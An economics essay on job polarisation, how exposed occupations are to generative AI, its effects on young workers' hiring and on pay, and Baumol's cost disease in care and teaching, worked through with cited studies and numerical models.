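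They estimate that this spending explains about a third of the growth in such jobs among workers without degrees in the 1990s, when top pay soared. They put the share for the 1980s at a tenth, though calculating it from their own figures gives something nearer 6%. The estimates are imprecise, and those with the most controls are only just statistically significant at the loosest conventional level.

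Each pair of economists also tested the other's explanation. Autor and Dorn controlled for growth in pay near the top of each zone's wage distribution and in hours worked by graduates, but neither factor accounted for the link between routine work and service jobs. Mazzolari and Ragusa controlled for each city's share of routine jobs and still found an effect of top pay. Both forces probably operated, and Mazzolari and Ragusa call the two approaches complementary. *Income-driven Labor Market Polarization*, a later paper by Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, extends the argument from the spending of the rich to rising incomes in general.

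Among care workers, the evidence on high earners covers babysitters and nannies but not aides for old and disabled people. Mazzolari and Ragusa put health services in a separate group of local jobs, where the link with top pay was at most half as strong and not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since a frail person's need for an aide depends little on how much lawyers earn, and public insurance often pays for the aide.

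### The dispute over polarisation

Two groups of economists doubt that low-paid work grew in the way Autor and Dorn describe. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) made their case in a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with links to labour unions. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) re-examined the survey records. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counts.

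| What is counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Service occupations, among all hours worked (Autor and Dorn) | 9.9% in 1980 | 12.9% in 2005 |
| Service occupations, among hours worked by people with no college education (Autor and Dorn) | 12.9% in 1980 | 19.8% in 2005 |
| All low-paid occupations, among all employment (Economic Policy Institute) | 21.1% in 1979 | 20.0% in 2007 |
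| People earning $11.71 an hour or less in 2018 dollars (Hunt and Nunn) | 25% in 1979 | 18% in 2018 |

Mishel and his co-authors accept that service occupations grew by 2.1 percentage points in their data between 1979 and 2007, but they point out that other low-paid occupations shrank. They also point out that middle-paid jobs had been declining since at least 1950, both in decades when inequality fell and in decades when it rose.

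Their objection about timing is harder to answer. Nearly all the pay growth in service occupations came in the second half of the 1990s, when the occupations' share of employment was flat. Most of the job growth came in the 2000s, when their pay was falling. Jobs and pay appear to have risen together when averaged over 25 years, but they mostly did not within individual decades. This undermines the argument that customer demand steadily pulled both up.

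Autor's later position partly answers the objection. According to Hunt and Nunn, he wrote in 2015 that computers would not generally be expected to raise pay at the bottom unless the labour market is tight. Low unemployment made the labour market tight in the late 1990s, and Congress had also raised the federal minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 in 1996 and 1997. But if the pay rise depended on a tight labour market or a higher minimum wage, computers alone do not explain it.

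Hunt and Nunn first grouped workers by pay rather than by occupation. They used four pay groups that were equal in size in 1979 and adjusted the boundaries only for inflation. By 2018 the top group, earning more than $25.25 an hour, had grown from 25% to 35% of workers. The two middle groups had shrunk, and so had the bottom one, after growing to 30% in the recession years of the early 1980s. Women moved up through the groups for most of the period. Men moved down in the 1980s, partly because unions declined, and moved partway back up in the 1990s.

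More people could still have been working in low-paid occupations if pay within those occupations was rising. In the early 1970s almost 70% of workers in the lowest-paid occupations were in the bottom pay group, compared with 50% in 2018. When Hunt and Nunn checked the occupations as well, they found that new Census Bureau occupation codes, introduced in 2000, had increased the number of people counted as having low-paid occupations. The monthly household survey used both sets of codes from 2000 to 2002, so they could measure the jump and remove it. After that correction, the share of employment in low-paid occupations had no upward trend until 2002, then grew until about 2012.

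They conclude that computers cannot be the cause, because both computerisation and the rise in inequality began long before 2002. They also calculate that 86% of the increase in wage inequality from 1973 to 2018 occurred among people in the same detailed occupation, which shifts between occupations cannot explain.

Autor replies, as Hunt and Nunn report, that workers without degrees do show polarisation when considered alone. Suppose 80 of every 100 workers have no degree, and 12 of those 80 hold low-paid jobs. Years later, only 55 have no degree, and 11 of those 55 hold low-paid jobs. Low-paid workers without degrees have fallen from 12% to 11% of the workforce, but the share of workers without degrees in low-paid jobs has risen from 15% to 20%. Rising education would then have hidden the effect of automation.

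Hunt and Nunn concede that this is possible but think it very hard to test. People without a degree were a smaller group in 2005 than in 1980, and probably a more disadvantaged one, so some of their move into low-paid work might have happened without computers. But the new codes cannot easily explain the differences between local labour markets. The codes applied everywhere at once, so they would produce faster growth in routine-heavy zones only if the reclassified jobs were concentrated there.

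The evidence that more workers without degrees moved into service jobs in places with a lot of routine work seems stronger than the evidence that low-paid work expanded nationwide before 2000. The first finding matters more to a clerk deciding what to do after losing her job. Both matter for aides' wages, because better-educated workers leaving low-paid occupations can offset the displaced workers entering them.

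### After 2005

The dispute over how to code occupations matters less for the 2000s. Hunt and Nunn find clear polarisation between 2000 and 2010, with growth at both ends of the occupational pay scale, while Mishel and his co-authors find growth only at the bottom. After 2012 the share of employment in low-paid occupations levelled off and then fell, reversing most of the earlier gain.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that the labour market had stopped polarising. Their figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), show that between 2016 and 2022 the low-paid and middle-paid shares of employment each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the high-paid share rose by slightly more than 4. Growth in low-paid service jobs stalled. Retail sales employment fell by a quarter in a decade,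 probably because of online shopping, so technology was now removing some of the jobs that displaced clerks might once have taken.

*Job Polarization in the US in the Twenty-First Century* (Dwyer, 2025) describes research that finds continuing pressure towards polarisation alongside periods of upgrading, in which employment shifts towards better-paid work. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, expects service industries to remain the large industries with the most job growth. The service sector can grow while service jobs stall because the sector also includes many well-paid occupations.

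Pay and employment in low-wage jobs followed different paths. Using detailed records from the government's survey of employers, Roh and Wilmers found that American wage inequality fell recently because pay in low-wage jobs gained on pay in middle-paid occupations, which were still shrinking. Inequality within jobs did not fall. When a kind of work becomes better paid while its share of employment declines, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of willing workers than a rise in customer demand. After the pandemic, many service employers had to raise wages to find staff.

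That improvement may have ended. Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reports in *The Wage Divide Is Widening Again and AI May Be to Blame* that advertised salaries in the top quarter of the pay scale rose by more than 30% between January 2023 and late 2025, while those in the bottom quarter rose by only about 10%. It also reports that job openings paying $30,000 or less fell by over half, but a fixed threshold exaggerates the decline, since ordinary pay rises lift some jobs above it. Advertised pay can also differ from what existing workers earn.

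Health and nursing aides are the main exception to the stall in service jobs. Hunt and Nunn left them out of their main series because their numbers were growing so fast and depended so much on government policy. With aides included, the fall in low-paid employment after 2012 is smaller. Hunt and Nunn attribute the growth to an ageing population and to more generous payments for home health care, introduced in 2000 by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Demand for aides grew largely because of ageing and public money, and much less because of cheaper goods or richer households.

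## How generative AI changes who gains and who is displaced

Unlike earlier software, generative AI systems do not need written rules for a task because they learn from examples, mostly large amounts of text and code. They can draft a contract, explain a tax form or find the fault in a program, although nobody has fully explained how lawyers, accountants and engineers do these things. These are abstract tasks, which computers used to help people with but did not take over.

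Professionals leave a written record of much of their work, which gives generative AI plenty to learn from. Hardly anyone writes down how to persuade a confused man to get into the shower, and a system that produces text cannot lift him. As a result, AI exposure tends to rise with pay, and hands-on care is among the least exposed work.

Ten years ago many economists expected automation to threaten mainly low-paid workers. In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, with the greatest risk in low-paid jobs that required little education. They thought machines would be limited in handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity and social skill. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argue that AI has since weakened all three limits. Spotify, for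 example, has announced that most of its developers now review code written by AI and no longer need to write their own. Research on how people use Microsoft Copilot puts writing, programming, sales and customer service among the work most exposed to AI. Frey and Osborne had rated many of those jobs fairly safe.

On average, higher-paid jobs are more exposed to generative AI, but customer service staff and data entry clerks are also highly exposed. Generative AI can therefore take over much of the clerical work that earlier software left to people, as well as much of the work of engineers.

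### How economists measure exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually start from O*NET, which lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. In a widely used set of scores, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a language model alone could let someone do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if this speedup would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

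A clerk who spends half his time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score 0.5 and the rest on tasks that score 0 would have a job exposure of 0.65. An aide who spends a tenth of her time writing notes and the rest washing, dressing and feeding clients would score 0.1.

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, proposed a stricter measure. They counted a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people were already using Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to tasks that users handed over entirely and half weight to tasks that users did together with the AI, then weighted each task by the time it takes. If people hand over tasks that fill a fifth of the clerk's day and use AI as a helper on another fifth, his exposure on this measure is 0.3.

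Actual use was far below what was possible. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%. Coverage was 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry clerks. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, had no coverage. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than this unexposed group, and 17.4% of the most exposed had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Anthropic's figures include only its own product, which people use heavily for coding, so they probably understate how much other workers use AI.

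The work of home health aides is minimally exposed to AI on most measures, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly employment figures by exposure. Teachers are harder to classify because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

A high score means that AI could save time on a job's tasks, but it doesn't show what employers and customers will do with the saving. As with earlier computers, firms may need more engineers if cheaper software leads them to order much more of it. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes. If AI does the easier parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, and specialists may earn more. If AI supplies the expertise, more people can do the job, and pay may fall. Pay could therefore rise in one job and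 fall in another with the same score.

Attempts to predict job losses from the tasks that jobs involve have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a prominent study that estimated that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

Broady and colleagues also checked the AI scores against employment and pay by occupation from 2019 to 2024. Jobs and pay both grew overall in occupations where Copilot was most applicable. Employment did worse in occupations that Frey and Osborne had put at high or moderate risk than in those they had called safe. This is a weak test of generative AI, though. ChatGPT, which made the technology popular, came out only in November 2022, and the pandemic had hit in-person jobs much harder than office jobs in the years before.

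### Who becomes more productive

In an early and influential study, *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The researchers argued that the AI had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their habits to the rest.

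If this pattern held generally, generative AI would narrow the gaps between people in the same job. Later experiments confirm it for simple tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in real workplaces, and beginners usually gained more when the task was simple. On complex tasks the results were mixed, and in some studies the more skilled workers gained more. Tasks counted as complex if they scored high on at least three of four features: the knowledge required, how unclear the goal is, how much the task depends on other tasks, and how much context a person needs to do it.

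More than 70% of the reviewed experiments involved simple tasks, so the evidence that beginners benefit comes largely from work unlike most professional work. Some participants also submitted the AI's answer unchanged. When workers do this, the gap between strong and weak workers closes because neither group is doing much of the work, and an employer might reasonably ask why it needs the weaker ones.

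Workers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Much better tools have since replaced those from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about programming now, but it is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate the time they save.

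Even if beginners gain most from AI, employers may want fewer of them. If call centre staff resolve 15% more enquiries per hour and the number of enquiries doesn't grow, the centre needs 13% fewer staff hours. The easiest way to cut those hours is to stop replacing people who leave, which hurts whoever would have been hired next.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers, show a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that were in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each after ChatGPT's release.

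Across all ages, AI has made little visible difference to employment, which grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%. Earlier versions of the research reported headline falls of 13% and 16%, but they used a different method, so those figures are not comparable with these.

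Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in these jobs grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. So far, the people AI may have displaced are mostly those who were never hired, so layoff counts do not include them.

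Young workers' employment also fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly hand tasks over to it. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside the AI, and workers over 40 did somewhat better there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is a better substitute for codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, than for tacit knowledge, learned through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the age gap, because the link between codified knowledge and slower hiring is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation.

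In the October 2026 update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, home health aides aged 22 to 25 had larger employment gains than any older group of aides, while programmers and customer service staff of the same age had lost jobs. An ageing population would increase care jobs anyway, so this doesn't mean that would-be programmers are becoming aides. Low exposure to AI doesn't guarantee work. Over the past year, employment of young women in the least exposed fifth of occupations fell by 3.6%.

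Young workers' employment growth differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but it is doubtful that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt graduates, perhaps including poorer schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls to 9 points and is only weakly significant. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, this adjustment removes some of its true effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also find that, among occupations with few graduates, exposed jobs shrank relative to others, which schooling alone cannot easily explain.

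The evidence on timing is also mixed. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs by the middle of 2020 and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so other forces probably caused the earlier part.

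Other researchers blame remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI and entry-level hiring weakened greatly once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on the payroll data and still found a link.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. But in education, health and public administration, the payroll data show exposed young workers falling 7 points behind,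 while the census survey shows them about 25 points ahead. Changes in how the Bureau weights survey responses account for about half of that lead. The evidence is therefore weakest for the sectors that employ most teachers and carers.

### What happened to people who used AI in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) identified which workers and firms used AI through a survey run with Denmark's statistics office. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered, from 11 exposed occupations including office clerks, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation before and after November 2022.

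Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it did not. But they had earned more before chatbots existed, and the gap did not widen afterwards. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. Even daily users, and those who said they saved over an hour a day, did no better. Among users, 97.7% said that AI had not affected their pay.

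Of the users, 85% said they had spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on tasks that AI created, such as checking its output. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, largely from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of it. It is less clear why the time savings did not affect pay. Employers may have been slow to reward the gains or workers may have overestimated them, and some workers may have been content with easier work at the same wage.

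Early-career jobs also declined in several Danish occupations exposed to generative AI, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of young workers any more than other firms did. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6 percentage point fall in the early-career share of employment.

### Why the findings differ

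Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment among the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI has not risen significantly since ChatGPT's release, relative to workers with no exposure. Their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession in which the rate doubled from 3% to 6%. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. That result was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall.

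| Research | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Employment to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 are 19% behind in exposed jobs; no comparable gap for older workers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users; firms that encourage AI and other firms | Pay, hours and jobs to December 2024 | No average effect above 2% on pay or hours |
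| Anthropic | Workers with high exposure and with none | Unemployment and new jobs | No clear rise in unemployment; 14% fall in young people's entry to exposed jobs |
| Broady and colleagues | Occupations by AI and automation scores | Employment and pay, 2019–24 | Growth in occupations with high AI scores |

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different people. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample in late 2022, so even a steep fall in their hiring barely changes an average for all workers. Unemployment figures can also miss them, because a graduate who cannot find a first job may stay in college, take other work or stop looking. The survey Massenkoff and McCrory used also often lists no occupation for someone who has never worked.

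The Danish and Chicago data end in 2024, while the American payroll gap kept widening until at least mid-2026. Over the same 18 months, AI became much better at completing whole pieces of work, so the Danish finding may not hold for 2026.

The remaining disagreement is about cause. Comparisons between occupations capture every change that affected them, including changes unrelated to AI. The Danish comparison avoids much of this problem, but it would miss a slowdown in which all the firms in an industry hold back on hiring while they wait to see what AI can do, because firms that have adopted AI would then look just like those that have not. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. In that case, AI might have reduced hiring before most firms used it much, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary hiring slump.

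AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some exposed American jobs. The 19% gap is better read as an upper limit on that effect, because it shrinks after controlling for other factors, and part of it appeared before AI was widely used.

### A narrower gap or a wider one

Generative AI could narrow the pay gap between degree holders and care workers by taking over tasks that graduates now do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. At the elasticity of 1.4 used earlier, losing a tenth of graduates' tasks would cut a skill premium of 1.5 to about 1.4. The gap could narrow without any rise in care aides' pay, which might even fall if some displaced graduates applied for similar jobs.

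AI could also narrow the gap by helping people with less training move up. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since 2022, especially into IT support and office work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employees'. People who change jobs often get a raise anyway, so AI does not account for all of that difference. The effect was absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of formal education, and the switchers were too few to affect average pay.

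Generative AI could also widen the gap between households that own AI and households that live on wages. AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that this can strengthen the firms that get ahead. If a company spends $5,000 on AI instead of $60,000 on a junior analyst, it saves $55,000. As with earlier software, the company's customers and owners share that saving, and the AI developer's owners earn a profit on the $5,000. A care aide benefits only if she buys what the company sells or owns some of its shares.

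Some firms are moving money from wages to AI before AI can replace the workers. Broady and colleagues cite the software company Oracle, which in March 2026 began layoffs that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees while it spent more on data centres. They also cite the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which suggested that firms were shifting money from technology jobs to AI even where AI was not replacing the workers.

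Graduates' pay could fall towards that of care workers while the owners of AI grew richer relative to both groups. Wage inequality would then fall even as the gap between households grew. Many graduate households would lose salary but gain from the shares in their pension funds.

The data to late 2026 show neither outcome clearly. In the United States, base pay has changed little with exposure to AI, for both new hires and existing staff. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed jobs, so some gains or losses could have been missed. None of the four studies in the table measures income from profits or shares, so they cannot test whether the gap between owners and other households is widening.

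AI would narrow the pay gap between graduates and care workers only if it displaced experienced graduates as well as beginners, because graduates in their forties hold far more of the jobs and earn far more of the pay than those in their early twenties. The first sign would probably be falling employment or smaller bonuses among people in their forties in occupations exposed to AI. In the payroll data to June 2026, their employment was still growing.

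## Why care and teaching cost more as other work becomes more productive

When technology raises pay in other jobs, some home care aides can leave for them, so an agency has to pay its aides more to keep them and charges families more. The economist William Baumol developed this idea with William Bowen in a study of the performing arts. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) extended it to schools, hospitals and city government.

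Baumol sorted work by what labour contributes to the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours it took to make, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. In teaching, the hours are much of what people want, and parents would object to a class of fifty even if the school counted it as a productivity gain. Five musicians playing a half-hour quintet use two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object if they played it faster. Baumol called the difference one of degree, because slow sectors do sometimes improve. Jet travel, for example, cut the time a New York professor needed to give a lecture in California. But such gains are sporadic, while those in manufacturing build on one another.

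### Two sectors and one wage

In Baumol's model, output per hour is constant in the slow sector, which here stands for care and teaching. In the fast sector, which stands for everything else, it grows at a steady rate r:

Y1 = a × L1

Y2 = b × L2 × e^(rt)

Y1 and Y2 are the outputs of the slow and fast sectors, L1 and L2 are the hours people work in them, t is time in years, and a and b are constants. Baumol assumed that labour is the only cost and that both sectors pay the same hourly wage, which starts at W and grows as fast as output per hour in the fast sector. After t years the wage is W × e^(rt). Dividing each sector's wage bill by its output gives the cost of one unit:

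Slow sector: W × e^(rt) × L1 / (a × L1) = (W/a) × e^(rt)

Fast sector: W × e^(rt) × L2 / (b × L2 × e^(rt)) = W/b

The cost of an hour of care rises as fast as wages do, without limit. In sectors where productivity grows quickly, higher output per hour offsets higher wages. Suppose everyone earns $20 an hour and a factory worker makes four lamps an hour, so the labor for each lamp costs $5. If output per hour and wages both grow 3% a year, both double in about 24 years. The factory worker then makes eight lamps an hour and earns $40, so a lamp still costs $5. A care aide also earns $40 an hour by then, but she still provides only one hour of care in that time, so the cost of that hour has risen from $20 to $40.

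Dividing the unit cost of care by the unit cost of lamps gives (b/a) × e^(rt), because the wage cancels out. If wages stood still in both sectors, care would still become more expensive relative to lamps at the same pace, because lamps would get cheaper. The argument holds only if the two wages move together. Baumol expected this in the long run because workers change jobs, though whether care workers' pay keeps up is a separate question.

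The effect on jobs and growth depends on what people buy as care becomes dearer. Baumol worked out what happens if the country keeps the two outputs in a fixed proportion, perhaps because the government subsidises the slow sector or because people want more of it as they get richer. The slow sector's share of all workers is then

L1/L = m × e^(rt) / (1 + m × e^(rt))

where L is all workers and m is the number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker at the start. Total output grows at r / (1 + m × e^(rt)), which is r multiplied by the share of workers still in the fast sector.

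The table starts with one worker in ten in care and teaching, so m is 1/9. It also includes a case where buyers partly switch to cheaper goods (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

| Years at 3% | Cost of an hour of care | Share of workers in care and teaching, fixed mix | Growth of total output, fixed mix | Share of workers in care and teaching, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | 10% | 2.7% | 10% |
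| 24 | $40 | 18% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 47 | $80 | 31% | 2.1% | 18% |
| 70 | $160 | 47% | 1.6% | 24% |

If the mix of output stayed fixed forever, the share of workers in care and teaching would approach 100% and growth would approach zero. The country would still keep getting richer. After 24 years it would have 82% more care and teaching and 82% more of everything else.

With an elasticity of one, households spend a constant share of their money on each sector and no workers move. In Baumol's equations, the hours of care then stay the same, and the output of the slow sector shrinks only relative to the growing output of goods. He nevertheless concluded that the slow sector's output might decline and perhaps vanish.

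### Can a richer society always afford care?

Suppose a family earns $3,000 a month by working 150 hours at $20 an hour, and spends $600, or 20% of its income, on 30 hours of care. After 24 years the same care costs $1,200. If the family's income has also doubled, to $6,000, care still takes 20% of it, which is the pay from 30 of its 150 hours of work. The family has $4,800 left for goods whose prices haven't changed, compared with $2,400 before.

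If the family's income is still $3,000, care takes 40% of it and leaves $1,800 for everything else. To keep the share at 20%, the family would have to cut its care to 15 hours. If its income had grown 1% a year, it would earn about $3,800 and spend 32% of it on care.

Baumol argued that societies can in principle afford ever more expensive services, because the productivity growth that raises their price also raises people's incomes. This is true for the family whose income doubled and for the country in the table. In his model it is true for everyone, because everyone earns the same wage.

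*Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in *Intereconomics*, argues that rising productivity keeps these services affordable only on average. If incomes grow unevenly, poorer households lose access to some services, especially in health and education, and providers lose customers. Baumol conceded much of this in his last book, in 2012, writing that "the cost disease disproportionally affects the poor."

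By his own reasoning, if aides' pay doubles because they could take better jobs, other people who could do those jobs should also get a rise. The people most at risk of falling behind are workers whose skills have lost value and those whose income doesn't follow wages, such as a widow on a pension that rises only with general prices. Pensioners also need a large share of the care. The real earnings of American men with only a high school diploma have fallen over the long run, so these men have done worse than the family whose income stood still.

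### What American industries show

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the argument on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices in industries with little technical progress clearly rose relative to prices elsewhere, as Baumol predicted. The quantity these industries produced fell relative to other industries.

Relative output fell, so the fixed mix of output that Baumol assumed in his gloomiest results did not hold across the whole economy. Several service industries with slow productivity growth still took a growing share of employment or national income, which fits an elasticity between zero and one. Buyers cut back as the price rose, but not by enough to stop their total spending from rising. The table's column for an elasticity of 0.5 is therefore probably the better guide.

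According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, American consumer prices for health care, education and child care rose much faster than the general price index between 1990 and 2020, while clothing, food and televisions became relatively cheaper.

The recent growth in health and social care jobs also fits the model, but it is weaker evidence. Haver Analytics attributes most of that growth to ageing populations and long-COVID backlogs, which would have drawn workers into care even if wages elsewhere had not risen.

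### Quality, regulation and substitutes

Critics have argued that statisticians underestimate how much services improve. A hospital may treat the same number of patients with the same staff as ten years ago but cure more of them. If official figures miss the improvement, they show a price rise when patients are paying more for better care. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* replies that a constant error in measuring the level of output doesn't affect its growth rate, and that the pattern also appears in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure.

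The point about growth rates is a weak reply because critics say the error grows as medicine improves a little every year. The evidence from industries that are easy to measure is a better reply. The objection seems stronger for hospitals than for home care, since there is little reason to think that an hour of help with washing and dressing is much better now than in 1990.

Regulation is another possible explanation for rising costs. If the law lets one carer look after at most four toddlers, output per hour is capped and the price of child care rises with wages. Nordhaus's comparison cannot separate this from Baumol's account, because productivity grows slowly and prices rise whether the limit comes from the law or from the nature of the work. The difference matters for policy, since a legislature can relax a rule. But many parents would want few children per carer even without a law, and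 Baumol thought that limits on class size came largely from people's worries about quality.

Care and teaching might keep getting relatively more expensive even without barriers to automation. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*) modelled European economies in which machines take over tasks in both public services and the private sector. Even if automation is equally fast in both, rising wages make public services relatively more expensive, because wages make up more of their costs. If wages are 80% of the cost of care and 60% of the cost of other things, a 10% wage rise adds about 8% to the cost of care and 6% to the cost of other things. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the effect on public budgets is small, raising European deficits by less than 0.1% of value added.

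Buyers may also switch to something cheaper. In the example behind the table, an elasticity of 2 would cut the share of workers in care and teaching from 10% to about 5% after 24 years, because spending would shift to goods. Baumol gave several examples of slow work that had nearly disappeared or become a luxury, including hand-worked furniture, tailored clothes and running large private houses. He also accepted that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live music, his best example of a slow sector. In a blog post, Coey (2025) gives this point more weight, arguing that innovation creates substitutes and that inventors stand to gain more from replacing a slow service as it becomes more expensive.

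The usual substitute for a paid care aide is a relative. Baumol expected amateurs to take over some services whose productivity grows slowly, and thought that quality would suffer. Relatives' time also costs money. A daughter who takes an hour off work to look after her father loses an hour's pay, and her pay has risen along with the aide's. In the model, where everyone earns the same wage, her hour costs the family as much as the aide's. Unpaid care saves money mainly when the relative has no job or earns less than the agency charges.

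### How slow work limits growth from AI

Baumol's prediction of slowing growth assumes that households directly buy the services whose productivity grows slowly. The economist Nicholas Oulton pointed out in 2001 that firms buy many of them too. If a factory buys accounting from a firm whose productivity grows slowly, that growth still adds to the factory's own, so moving workers into accounting can raise total growth. According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, Hartwig and Krämer tested this in six of the seven largest rich economies. Business services had grown in importance, but their total factor productivity had fallen, so they pulled growth down. Oulton suspects errors in the data. The dispute hardly affects personal care, which households mostly use themselves.

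Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's reasoning to tasks instead of industries. In their model, the economy needs many tasks, people or machines do each one, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. With an elasticity of 0.5 and other technology held constant, output is

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

where β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines and L is labour. Suppose machines do half the tasks and there is one unit each of machines and labour, so output is 2. Ten units of machines raise it to 3.6 and a hundred units to just under 4. No number of machines can raise it above 4, because people still do the other half of the tasks. Meanwhile, the labour share of income rises from 50% to 91% with ten units of machines and 99% with a hundred, since human work is the scarce part.

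The labour share falls when machines take over new tasks and rises when they become more plentiful in the tasks they already do. With ten units of machines doing 90% of the tasks, output is 11 and the labour share drops to 11%. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of income even when they do almost none of the tasks.

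Growth can explode in this model if machines take over every task. If a few essential tasks remain hard to improve, they limit output even with a superintelligent AI. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth. But this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of one, growth can explode while people still do some of the work, provided machines do enough of the rest.

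Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how tight this limit is. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that accounts for a share s of national output. With an elasticity of σ, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They set σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.3. By this formula, if machines with unlimited productivity did all the cognitive work that now makes up a third of output, total output would rise by only 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). The gain would be 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple at 0.75.

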